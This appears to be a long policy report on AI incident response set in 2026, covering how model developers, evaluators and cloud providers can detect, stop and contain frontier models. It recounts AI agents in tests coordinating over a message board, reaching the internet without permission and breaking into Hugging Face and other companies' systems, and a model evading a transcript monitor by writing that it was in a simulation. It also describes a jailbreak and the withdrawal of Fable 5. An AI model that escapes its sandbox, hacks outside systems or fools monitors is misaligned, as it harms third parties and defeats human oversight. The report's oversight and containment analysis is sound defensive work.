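Irregular and Anthropic still describe the set-up differently. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular says the instructions gave the target's internal addresses, but Anthropic says they set no limits on where Claude could look. Both statements about the instructions could be true, since instructions can list addresses without restricting Claude to them. But the two companies should have agreed on such details in writing before the first run.

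### OpenAI's own environment

The Irish Times also links Irregular to the Hugging Face break-in, but according to OpenAI's report, it happened in OpenAI's own research environment. ComplexDiscovery treats OpenAI's incident with an outside evaluator as a separate case. The break-in therefore did not involve a misunderstanding with a contractor. OpenAI also had several warnings before it happened.

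| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the package service to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After the service broke down, responders found that someone had taken control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
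| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of identities and permissions | Began stopping the tests |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and started breaking into Hugging Face three days later. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the report as an admission that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

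OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence about the attack, and they had to share it to recognise that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only after an internal alert on 19 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

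Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company analysed them with an openly available model on its own hardware because the safeguards on other companies' models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. A developer that plans to investigate incidents with its own model should check beforehand that the model's classifiers won't block the work.

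Hugging Face's good records also helped other companies. Its investigation helped OpenAI identify the cause, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic then told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular was warning other developers within days.

METR's investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence, much as a developer depends on a cloud company. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI assembled the data and could redact non-public details from the published report. METR says that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data, though a small fraction of the activity was still missing. There was also too much text for the investigators to read themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents that often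 made mistakes.

Independent investigators also need to know the conditions of a test. The Decoder reports that METR says they should establish, among other things, which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. Transcripts contain only some of this information, so the developer also has to keep the test's settings, including the network rules that applied that day.

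### What the developers changed

Anthropic started a company-wide security drive in April. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

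Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors tests of unreleased models as they run. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules for evaluators. The sandbox must have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should confirm this before every test. The evaluator should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and run a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise.

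Anthropic's instructions to a model must now set a limit, such as "You should not access the internet". Anthropic previously told the model that it had no access, which left it with no rule to follow if that turned out to be wrong.

Evaluators must also check that each task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task keeps looking for another way to finish it and may end up on somebody else's machine. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks. The 198 that no model had ever solved, about 22%, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

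OpenAI is putting high-risk agents behind two independent layers of network isolation, with no direct or indirect route to the internet. It is adding sensors to individual machines and standardizing how it collects control-plane and network records across its research systems. It also promises to settle who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, which was unclear in June.

OpenAI has expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

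That claim rests on a test OpenAI ran itself, after the event, against an attack it had already studied. In Anthropic's equivalent test, a new live classifier caught the three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth, but separate monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, would have missed the malicious package. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor rated the run on that basis. Network records don't depend on what the model writes about itself.

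An hour is also slow for some attacks. The malicious package was online for about an hour, so under OpenAI's timetable staff might have paused the agent just as the registry removed the package. Automatic blocking works better for actions that spread quickly, although a false alarm would spoil a test that may have run for more than a day.

### Was outsourcing to blame?

Outsourcing contributed to the Irregular cases because it let each company assume the other had checked the connection. It also spread one supplier's mistake to several developers. But either company could have found the fault by trying to reach an outside website from the sandbox before the test began. Anthropic says it is fixing the problem as if it were solely responsible. That is the right approach for a developer, because the evaluator's mistakes put the developer's model on the internet.

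Unclear ownership explains more, because it affected OpenAI too. Its staff saw warning signs but treated them as a fault in one test, and nobody with a view of the whole problem stopped the work. OpenAI ran everything itself but still had technical faults unrelated to ownership, including unknown flaws in the package service.

OpenAI recognised its incident in nine days, while Anthropic and Google took months to recognise theirs. This is only weak evidence that in-house systems are easier to watch, because OpenAI's agents were far more conspicuous. They overloaded a service, set off alarms and attacked a company that announced the attack. Claude's break-ins involved single agents in a handful of runs.

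Some evaluators, such as government institutes that test a model's dangers, may have good reason to hide their methods from the developer, which might otherwise train the model to pass. The developer can still check containment without seeing the test questions or scores. It needs proof that the sandbox was sealed before the run, and an immediate alert if anything connects to an address outside the agreed list. For its own tests and those run by contractors it pays, the developer should also approve the network settings and keep the full records.

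The compute provider runs the network beneath the sandbox, so it can record connections where an agent can't reach them, even after taking over the whole test machine. A developer could tell the provider which networks should never contact the internet and ask it to alert both companies whenever one does. The provider wouldn't have to read transcripts or judge what the agent was trying to do.

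## Who must be able to stop a model, and how?

When the first alerts about its agents came in, OpenAI had not settled who could pause its tests. Renting computers adds another difficulty, because the person who decides to stop a model and the person who can carry out that decision may work for different companies. Stopping a model can mean anything from closing one customer's account to switching off a data hall.

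The idea of matching the response to the danger goes back to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for developers that discover a danger after they have released a model. The plan built on an earlier list of controls by Shevlane and colleagues. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove some of its abilities, ban certain uses or shut it down. It can also combine these responses, for example by limiting use by the public but not by approved emergency services.

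O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to prepare all this in advance. A developer should name the people who decide, set the triggers, tell customers that restrictions are possible, and get its compute providers to adopt the same procedures. It should also keep control of access to its model and take particular care where a partner holds the weights. That advice is hard to follow on rented machines, where the provider controls some of the ways to stop a model.

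### Seven stops and who controls them

The stops below run roughly from narrow to broad. The times are estimates and assume that somebody has prepared the command beforehand.

| Stop | Time once ordered | What it leaves running | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Seconds to minutes | Everyone else's use, and the same person's other accounts | Yes, at once |
| Restrict a capability | Minutes with an existing switch, days or weeks for a new classifier | The rest of the model | Yes |
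| Withdraw the model from one platform | Minutes to hours | The model on other platforms, and perhaps idle copies in memory | Yes, though customers may have left |
| End a job | Seconds to minutes | Other jobs, and programs an agent has started elsewhere | Yes, but unsaved work is lost |
| Cut the network | Seconds to minutes | The model and its agents, inside the isolated machines | Yes |
| Revoke the keys to the weights | Seconds | Every copy already in memory | Yes if the key is disabled, no if it is deleted without a backup |
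| Switch off the power | Minutes if someone is on site | Copies in other buildings, and files on disk | Yes, slowly, and unsaved work is lost |

A narrow stop harms fewer users than a full one, but it works only if it covers the whole problem. In spring 2026, Anthropic cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos at the US government's request, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). That was enough because the government was worried about only one customer. Cutting off one customer would not have stopped the hacktivist who kept switching between stolen keys.

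When an agent breaks out of a test, cutting its network connection is often a better first step than cutting the power, because the agent can no longer reach other companies' machines and investigators can still examine what is in memory. Neither step affects what the agent has already left elsewhere. For example, ending Anthropic's test would not have removed the malicious package from the 15 systems that ran it.

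The next table shows who can usually carry out each stop.

| Stop | Leased cluster | Shared cloud | Managed model platform | Customer's closed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Developer | Developer, and the provider if it handles sign-in | Provider | Customer |
| Restrict a capability | Developer | Developer | Provider, or the developer if the contract lets it adjust the classifiers | Customer, by installing an update |
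| Withdraw the model | Developer | Developer | Provider, at the developer's request | Customer |
| End a job | Developer | Developer or provider | Provider | Customer |
| Cut the network | Developer inside the cluster, owner at the outer connection | Developer for its own account, provider for everything | Provider | Customer |
| Revoke the keys | Developer, if it runs the key server | Developer, if it runs the key server | Provider, unless the developer has kept the key | Customer |
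| Switch off the power | Owner | Provider | Provider | Customer or its contractor |

The developer loses most of its ways to stop a model when it moves from a shared cloud to a managed platform. It can still decide that a model must stop, but someone at the provider has to carry out the decision.

### Why revoking the keys doesn't stop a running model

A model needs its key only while it loads. If the developer disables the key after that, the decrypted copy in the chips' memory keeps answering requests until the program ends or the power goes off. The machine may also have kept the key to the weights file, and could then decrypt the file on its disk again without contacting the key server.

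The developer therefore has to end the running copies as well, but the operator should disable the key first. The software that manages large clusters usually restarts any program that fails, so if the operator ends the copies first, the machines may fetch the key and load the model again within minutes. After disabling the key, the operator should restart the machines to clear their memory, erase any stored copy of the file key, and then send test requests to check that no copy responds.

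Restarting the machines depends on the provider's control plane, so an intruder who has taken it over, or a provider that refuses to help, can keep a loaded copy of the model running.

A developer can rely less on the provider to stop a model by making the model's permission to run expire. The program that holds the weights could request a new permit from the developer's server every 15 minutes and erase the weights if none arrived. The provider could remove that check from ordinary software, but this would be much harder if the program ran in an enclave and the key server released the key that decrypts the weights only to an unaltered version. With permits this short, however, a failure of the developer's server would stop every copy of the model within 15 minutes.

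### How much time a request to the provider adds

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to detect that a model is doing something dangerous and 20 minutes to decide to stop it. The developer's own command then takes one minute to work. A request to the provider takes 60 minutes, because the provider has to confirm who is calling, find somebody with the authority to act and change the service in every region. These numbers are illustrative. The last column shows what happens if the system pauses the model automatically and people decide afterwards whether to resume it.

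| Minutes spent | Developer's own command | Request to the provider | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deciding | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Carrying out | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 90 | 11 |

When the developer has to ask the provider to stop a model, deciding faster saves little time. Cutting the decision from 20 minutes to 5 only reduces the total from 90 minutes to 75. The developer would save far more time by negotiating for its own command on the provider's platform, one that can only disable a single model version in every region. If the model is sold through several clouds, it keeps running until the slowest of them has stopped it.

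Whether 31 minutes is fast enough depends on the danger. The thief who could copy the weights in 27 minutes would finish before the developer's own command took effect. Even the automatic pause would come after the thief had taken about 40% of the file. With outgoing traffic capped at 10 megabytes a second, the thief would have less than 3% of the file after 90 minutes, so even the slow request would stop the theft in time. A developer that can't get a fast stop from its provider should put more effort into limits, such as this cap, that give a slow stop time to work.

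### How Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best public record of a model being stopped across several companies dates from the week in June 2026 when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. He then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

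Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes and provided no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had declined (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*).

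The Commerce Department then imposed export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei the goal was to take the models offline.

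| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday, 1 pm | The government sets a 90-minute deadline, according to the source at Anthropic |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable |
| Saturday, 4:25 am | Netlify announces that requests to Fable are failing |

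The times of the companies' notices come from two services that copy status pages, IsDown (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026) for Anthropic and Pingoru (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026) for AWS. The AWS notice covered "all users in all regions" and told customers that other models, including Opus 4.8, still worked.

The withdrawal also affected companies that had built Claude into their own products. GitHub suspended Fable throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day (GitHub, 2026). Netlify, a web-hosting company whose AI Gateway passes customers' requests to outside models, posted its notice more than seven hours after Anthropic's, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). In the meantime, Netlify's customers may have looked for a fault in their own software.

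Restoring the models took 19 days. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged its first changes insufficient, a US official told Axios. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

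The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic promised only to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, but the consultancy Classmethod was able to try the model on Bedrock that same day, according to its article *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

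### Would this have worked in an emergency?

The case shows that a developer can get a model withdrawn from several companies' services on a Friday night, but also that it depended on those companies to act. On Bedrock, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access, and AWS did. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic posted its own, but the notices don't show when requests stopped working, so the real delay could have been shorter or longer.

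Anthropic issued its own notice three and a half hours after the order. It was still talking to the government during that time, so nobody outside can tell how long the decision took and how long the engineers needed. In an emergency, the developer would want to know these two times separately, because better rules speed up the decision and better tools the engineering work.

The companies also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. The order threatened civil and criminal penalties, and Amazon, which owns AWS, had reported the jailbreak. If Anthropic had called with only an unexplained suspicion and no order, AWS might have asked for evidence before stopping a model that was earning it money.

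Finally, the companies announced an end to customers' access, which is the right remedy for misuse by customers. The notices don't mention keys, or copies of the weights still loaded on the machines. If an intruder had been stealing the weights, or an agent had been acting on its own inside the data centre, ending customers' access would have done little to stop it.

The missing nationality check matters for any narrow stop, because a developer can block one group only if it can recognise the group's members before the crisis. O'Brien and colleagues foresaw this problem with people who use a model through another company's product, since the developer may not know who they are. On a managed platform, even direct customers' identity records belong to the provider.

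### Was it a false alarm?

Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every other model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

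But the government had reasons for concern besides Amazon's report. According to Wheatley, a team leader at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote on 9 June that his team had jailbroken Fable for single questions within a few hours. After two more days of testing, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an attack. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. On this evidence, Amazon's finding alone did not justify a worldwide withdrawal, although Fable's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's confidence suggested.

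Anthropic eventually solved the problem by restricting a capability, the second-narrowest stop in the table, but building the classifier took up to two weeks. It might have gained that time by sending every security-related request to Opus 4.8, which was already Fable's fallback. Many honest programmers would have got worse answers, but everybody else could have kept using Fable.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools would, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests are right. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting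 up a team to monitor incoming reports around the clock.

The scale could make the next dispute shorter, but it covers only jailbreaks, and Anthropic hasn't set a deadline for confirming a jailbreak. By contrast, OpenAI has a 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert about its own agents. Anthropic's post on the redeployment doesn't mention drills for withdrawing a model or a target time for returning customers to an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that an earlier version may have the same flaw, so a developer may need to withdraw several versions at once.

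False alarms are less disruptive when the stop is short. If a system automatically paused a model once a week, and staff took 20 minutes each time to find that nothing was wrong, the model would be unavailable for about 17 hours a year, or 0.2% of the time. Many businesses could tolerate that, as long as their software was designed for the pauses and could switch to another model.

### Users who depend on the model

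O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden shutdown can break customers' products and, in some industries, cause deaths. They propose fallbacks such as an older model or a human operator. The hospital that summarises referral letters could move to Opus 4.8 during a withdrawal, but only if its staff had already tested their tool with that model. Otherwise doctors would have to read the letters in full, which is slower but safe.

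The June case is weak evidence about this kind of harm, because Fable had been on sale for only three days. O'Brien and colleagues made the same point about two older withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other systems relied on them. A model that hospitals and banks have used for a year would be much harder to stop.

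A developer could exempt such customers from a shutdown when the danger comes from anonymous users. But the exemption would not protect against attackers who can take over the exempt accounts, which is why the company in one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios decides to cut off everyone. Nor would it protect against a model that was itself behaving dangerously.

Contracts currently leave most of this risk with the customer. Solicitors Journal (2026) reports that AI vendors' standard terms often excuse the vendor from providing the service after a government order, while the customer usually still has to pay. Large customers may be able to negotiate proper notice, a lower fee when they have to use a weaker model, or the right to leave without a penalty. The article's more useful advice is to avoid building a critical process around one model.

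The developer also loses money when it stops a model, so it may wait too long. Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing when officials asked it to withdraw its newest product. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had paused access itself. The risk of delay is a reason to let a regulator or provider force a stop. The case for giving the developer its own fast stop command still holds, because an outsider's power to stop a model doesn't help a developer that wants to stop it quickly.

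### Keeping the stop out of the wrong hands

A command that can stop a model everywhere is a target. A resentful employee could use it to damage the company, and an intruder could use it to extort money or disable a customer's defences. An AI agent might find the credentials for it, as OpenAI's agents found those for a monitoring tool. An outsider might not need credentials if the provider acts on a convincing phone call from someone claiming to work for the developer.

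Two-person approval would prevent much of this, but it would also slow down the response to a real emergency, especially at night. The developer can instead require more approval for stops that could do more damage. One person on duty could pause a model for 30 minutes, after which it would resume unless a colleague confirmed the stop. A longer withdrawal would need two people. Deleting a key would need two people and a waiting period, because it can't be undone. Disabling the key during the wait would prevent new copies from loading just as well as deleting it.

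A pause that ends automatically is risky if the colleague who must confirm it can't be reached, so for its most dangerous models the developer may prefer a pause that lasts until two people agree to lift it. An insider could then keep a model offline for longer, but the others would know who had done it. Restarting a model also needs agreement from two people, because someone who wants to misuse it has more to gain from turning it on than from turning it off.

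The developer and the provider can agree in advance on a list of people authorised to make requests to the provider and a number to call back. They should test this arrangement with a harmless request, such as withdrawing a model version that nobody uses.

Restricting who can use the stop command leaves other ways to stop a model. According to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), a mistaken rule about usage credits prevented people from selecting Fable on Anthropic's own services on 17 July 2026. The incident lasted 71 minutes, and Anthropic applied a fix 16 minutes after it opened the incident. Someone with access to the billing system could block access to a model in the same way on purpose, so a developer that protects its emergency stop should also check who can change prices, quotas and the list of models on sale.

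## What happens if the provider fails, is breached or takes the machines back?

A developer can lose its stop commands when the provider's systems fail, even if it prepared them carefully. Its classifiers, records and alarms often run on the same rented machines as the model or depend on the same sign-in system. An outage, a break-in or the end of a lease can therefore compromise these safeguards as well as reduce revenue.

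If the power fails across a data centre, the model and its monitoring stop together. Customers suffer, but nobody can misuse the model there. The greater danger is that the model keeps running after the developer can no longer monitor or stop it.

### Outages that leave the model running

Google Cloud had an outage on 12 June 2025, which Google's incident report traced to a program that checks each request to its cloud services for permissions and quotas. A policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the program worldwide. Machines already running kept working, but customers had trouble using the tools that manage them. Google's status page also went down, which delayed its first public notice by about an hour. Some customers also lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud.

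A model on those machines could have kept answering requests while the developer's command to shut it down failed. Running the model in several Google regions wouldn't have helped, because the fault affected all of them.

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 began in one region, Northern Virginia. Two automated programs that maintain internet addresses interfered with each other and left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, without an address. Full recovery took most of a day. Again, machines that were already on kept running, but customers struggled to start new ones.

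Some services in other regions failed because they depended on the sign-in system in Virginia. According to AWS's account of the outage, customers of its Redshift data warehouse in every region could not use a common type of login to run queries for about an hour and a half. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account system then locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A developer that sells through Bedrock and needs AWS to stop a model should therefore have a way to reach AWS's staff without going through the support centre.

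A second company offers no protection against the first one's failure if it depends on the first. Many businesses use Cloudflare, a network company, to control who can sign in to their internal systems. During Google's outage, new sign-ins failed for about two and a half hours because a Cloudflare storage service relied partly on Google. A developer that had chosen Cloudflare for emergency access to its Google machines would have lost that access along with the machines.

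The expiring permits described in the previous section avoid part of this problem because the developer can stop the model without reaching the machine. But the server that issues the permits has to run outside the cloud where the model runs. The developer must also decide in advance what a model does when its classifier stops responding. A highly capable model should refuse requests until the classifier is back. An older model that hospitals rely on could keep working for a few minutes and save its traffic to be checked later.

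### When somebody breaks into the provider

In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge sign-ins and read Exchange Online email. Microsoft's systems accepted the forged sign-ins, so the hackers didn't need the victims' passwords. A similar theft at a cloud company could let an intruder into a developer's account without tricking any of the developer's staff. A key server outside that cloud would still release the decryption key for the weights only to a machine that passed the server's checks.

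Companies that rent out AI chips have also had flaws in the separation between tenants. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed one in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, software that gives containers (packaged programs that share one operating system) access to AI chips. A customer could exploit it with a three-line file to take control of the machine running the container, including other customers' data and models on it. In 2024, Wiz uploaded hostile models to Hugging Face and Replicate, which run models for their users, and found ways to reach other customers' material on both.

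Wiz was looking for flaws to report, so these cases aren't evidence that criminals stole any weights. They are also weak evidence about the security of a large cloud that separates its tenants with a hypervisor, a stronger barrier than a container. But many providers used the same Nvidia software, so an attacker with one working method could have tried it on several providers.

When a provider reports a break-in, the developer should disable its keys at that site and shut down the model copies running there. It also has to distrust recent alerts and logs from the site, since the intruder may have altered them. If the intruder has copied the decrypted weights, these steps won't recover them, so the developer needs to hear about a suspected break-in before the provider finishes investigating.

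### The Colossus lease

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX owns both the data centre and the developer of Grok, a rival to Claude. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic planned to use them mainly to answer Claude subscribers' requests, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

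SpaceX's Colossus data centre reportedly used less than half its computing capacity in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

In February, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". When the lease became public, he wrote on X that Anthropic's staff had impressed him, but that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that this condition was not in the press release and that it was unclear whether it was in the contract. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk himself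 would decide what counted as harm and called this a new kind of supply chain risk.

On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed the terms of its agreements with Anthropic in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

On 28 May, Musk described a shorter deal, a 180-day lease that either side could end with 90 days' notice after that period. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the machines back, and he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* noted that SpaceX's filing did not mention a six-month lease.

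The final prospectus, dated 12 June, partly explains the difference. Under the terms it describes, either company could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, which makes a minimum of six months according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. That fits Musk's account if his 180 days included the notice period. His wording suggests the notice was additional, which would make the minimum about nine months.

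The terms had changed again by October, when Anthropic filed its own prospectus. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings.

| Term | In the companies' filings | In Musk's posts on X |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Through May 2029 (June); into 2029 (October) | 180 days, possibly longer |
| Price | $1.25 billion a month (June); about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything (October) | Could rise, fall or stay the same on renewal |
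| Earliest notice | After three months (June); after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other (October) | After 180 days |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |
| Taking machines back for SpaceX's own use | Possible by giving notice | Might be necessary if computing becomes scarce |
| Taking machines back if Claude harms humanity | No such condition reported | SpaceX reserves the right |

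Cape Fear Advisors calculates that, under the October terms, SpaceX could not end the first agreement before early April 2027 or the second before the end of May. In the summer, Anthropic had much less protection against termination.

SpaceX also has good reasons to keep Anthropic as a tenant. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that one customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July not to sabotage Anthropic. On 18 November, he said Anthropic was highly likely to keep renting and wanted much more capacity.

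But SpaceX could probably replace Anthropic. On 1 June, its lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily redeploy the machines to other customers or use them for its own models. SpaceX also acknowledged in its prospectus that it had to balance customers' needs against its own, such as training Grok 5, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and thought the main risk was that Musk would change his mind.

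If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have 90 days to find other chips in a market with few to spare. If it could not, it would have to divide a smaller supply between customers, research and safety checs, since classifiers need chips too. Staff would also be moving the service in a hurry, and could easily start a model without all its safeguards. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that somebody could disable safeguards by accident, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

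SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, would also get back disks and machines that had held Claude's weights. SpaceX's prospectus confirms that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. Ownership would help Anthropic in court but would not prevent copying, so Anthropic should wipe the machines itself and delete the site's keys while it still controls the cluster.

The condition about harming humanity could be worse than the notice period if SpaceX used it to take the machines back at once. It could also deter developers from disclosing incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real companies' systems, which a hostile provider could easily describe as harm. SpaceX doesn't seem to have used the condition that way, since the two companies expanded their agreements between May and October. Still, a developer should insist that the contract state any such right,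 define harm and name someone other than the provider to judge it. A later section covers whether providers should have this kind of power at all.

A provider can also lose its machines against its will. TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* reports that a lawsuit in July sought a court order to shut down gas turbines that power Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents capacity, because SpaceX allegedly lacked the permits to run them. Smaller providers could run out of money. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If such a company went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell the machines quickly, and the staff who had promised to erase the disks might already have left.

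### Investor, seller, supplier and rival

Amazon rents machines to Anthropic, sells Claude through Bedrock, owns shares in Anthropic and trains competing models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with US officials before the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral and based on one unnamed source. Amazon did not confirm the account. A spokesman said that governments often asked the company for advice on security risks and that it kept those discussions private.

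Amazon stood to lose from the withdrawal as a shareholder and seller, but it might gain as a rival. It also had a legitimate reason to speak to the government, because it runs computers for thousands of organisations that an attacker might target with Fable's help. A single unnamed source can't establish which of these considerations mattered to Jassy. Whatever his motive, the jailbreak was real, and other people could repeat the tests used to judge how serious it was.

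Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it a financial interest but little formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its class N shares normally carry no votes and belong mainly to "strategic business partners". Thezvi lists Google and Amazon among the holders. The prospectus also warns that cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement and access to chips.

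A cloud provider that discovers a flaw in a developer's model should be free to tell the government. But the developer's security team should get the full evidence at the same time, so the developer can start fixing the flaw. The provider should also keep the staff who test other companies' models apart from the staff who build its own, because both groups could use a report on a rival's weaknesses.

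### Is it safer to use several providers?

A developer that uses several providers is less likely to lose all its machines at once. But each additional provider that holds the model weights is another place where thieves could steal them.

Suppose a developer gives its weights to five providers, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of having them stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, in one year and about 14% over three years.

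Suppose each provider is down 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. If their outages are independent, two providers would both be down 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or 32 seconds a year. With five, the time when all are down is too short to matter.

Neither sum is reliable, because providers share software, suppliers and customers. The table compares independent risks with a case in which causes affecting all providers at once account for half of each provider's theft risk and a tenth of its downtime. All these rates are invented for illustration.

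| Providers | Yearly chance of a theft, independent | Yearly chance of a theft, half the risk shared | All down at once, independent | All down at once, a tenth of downtime shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
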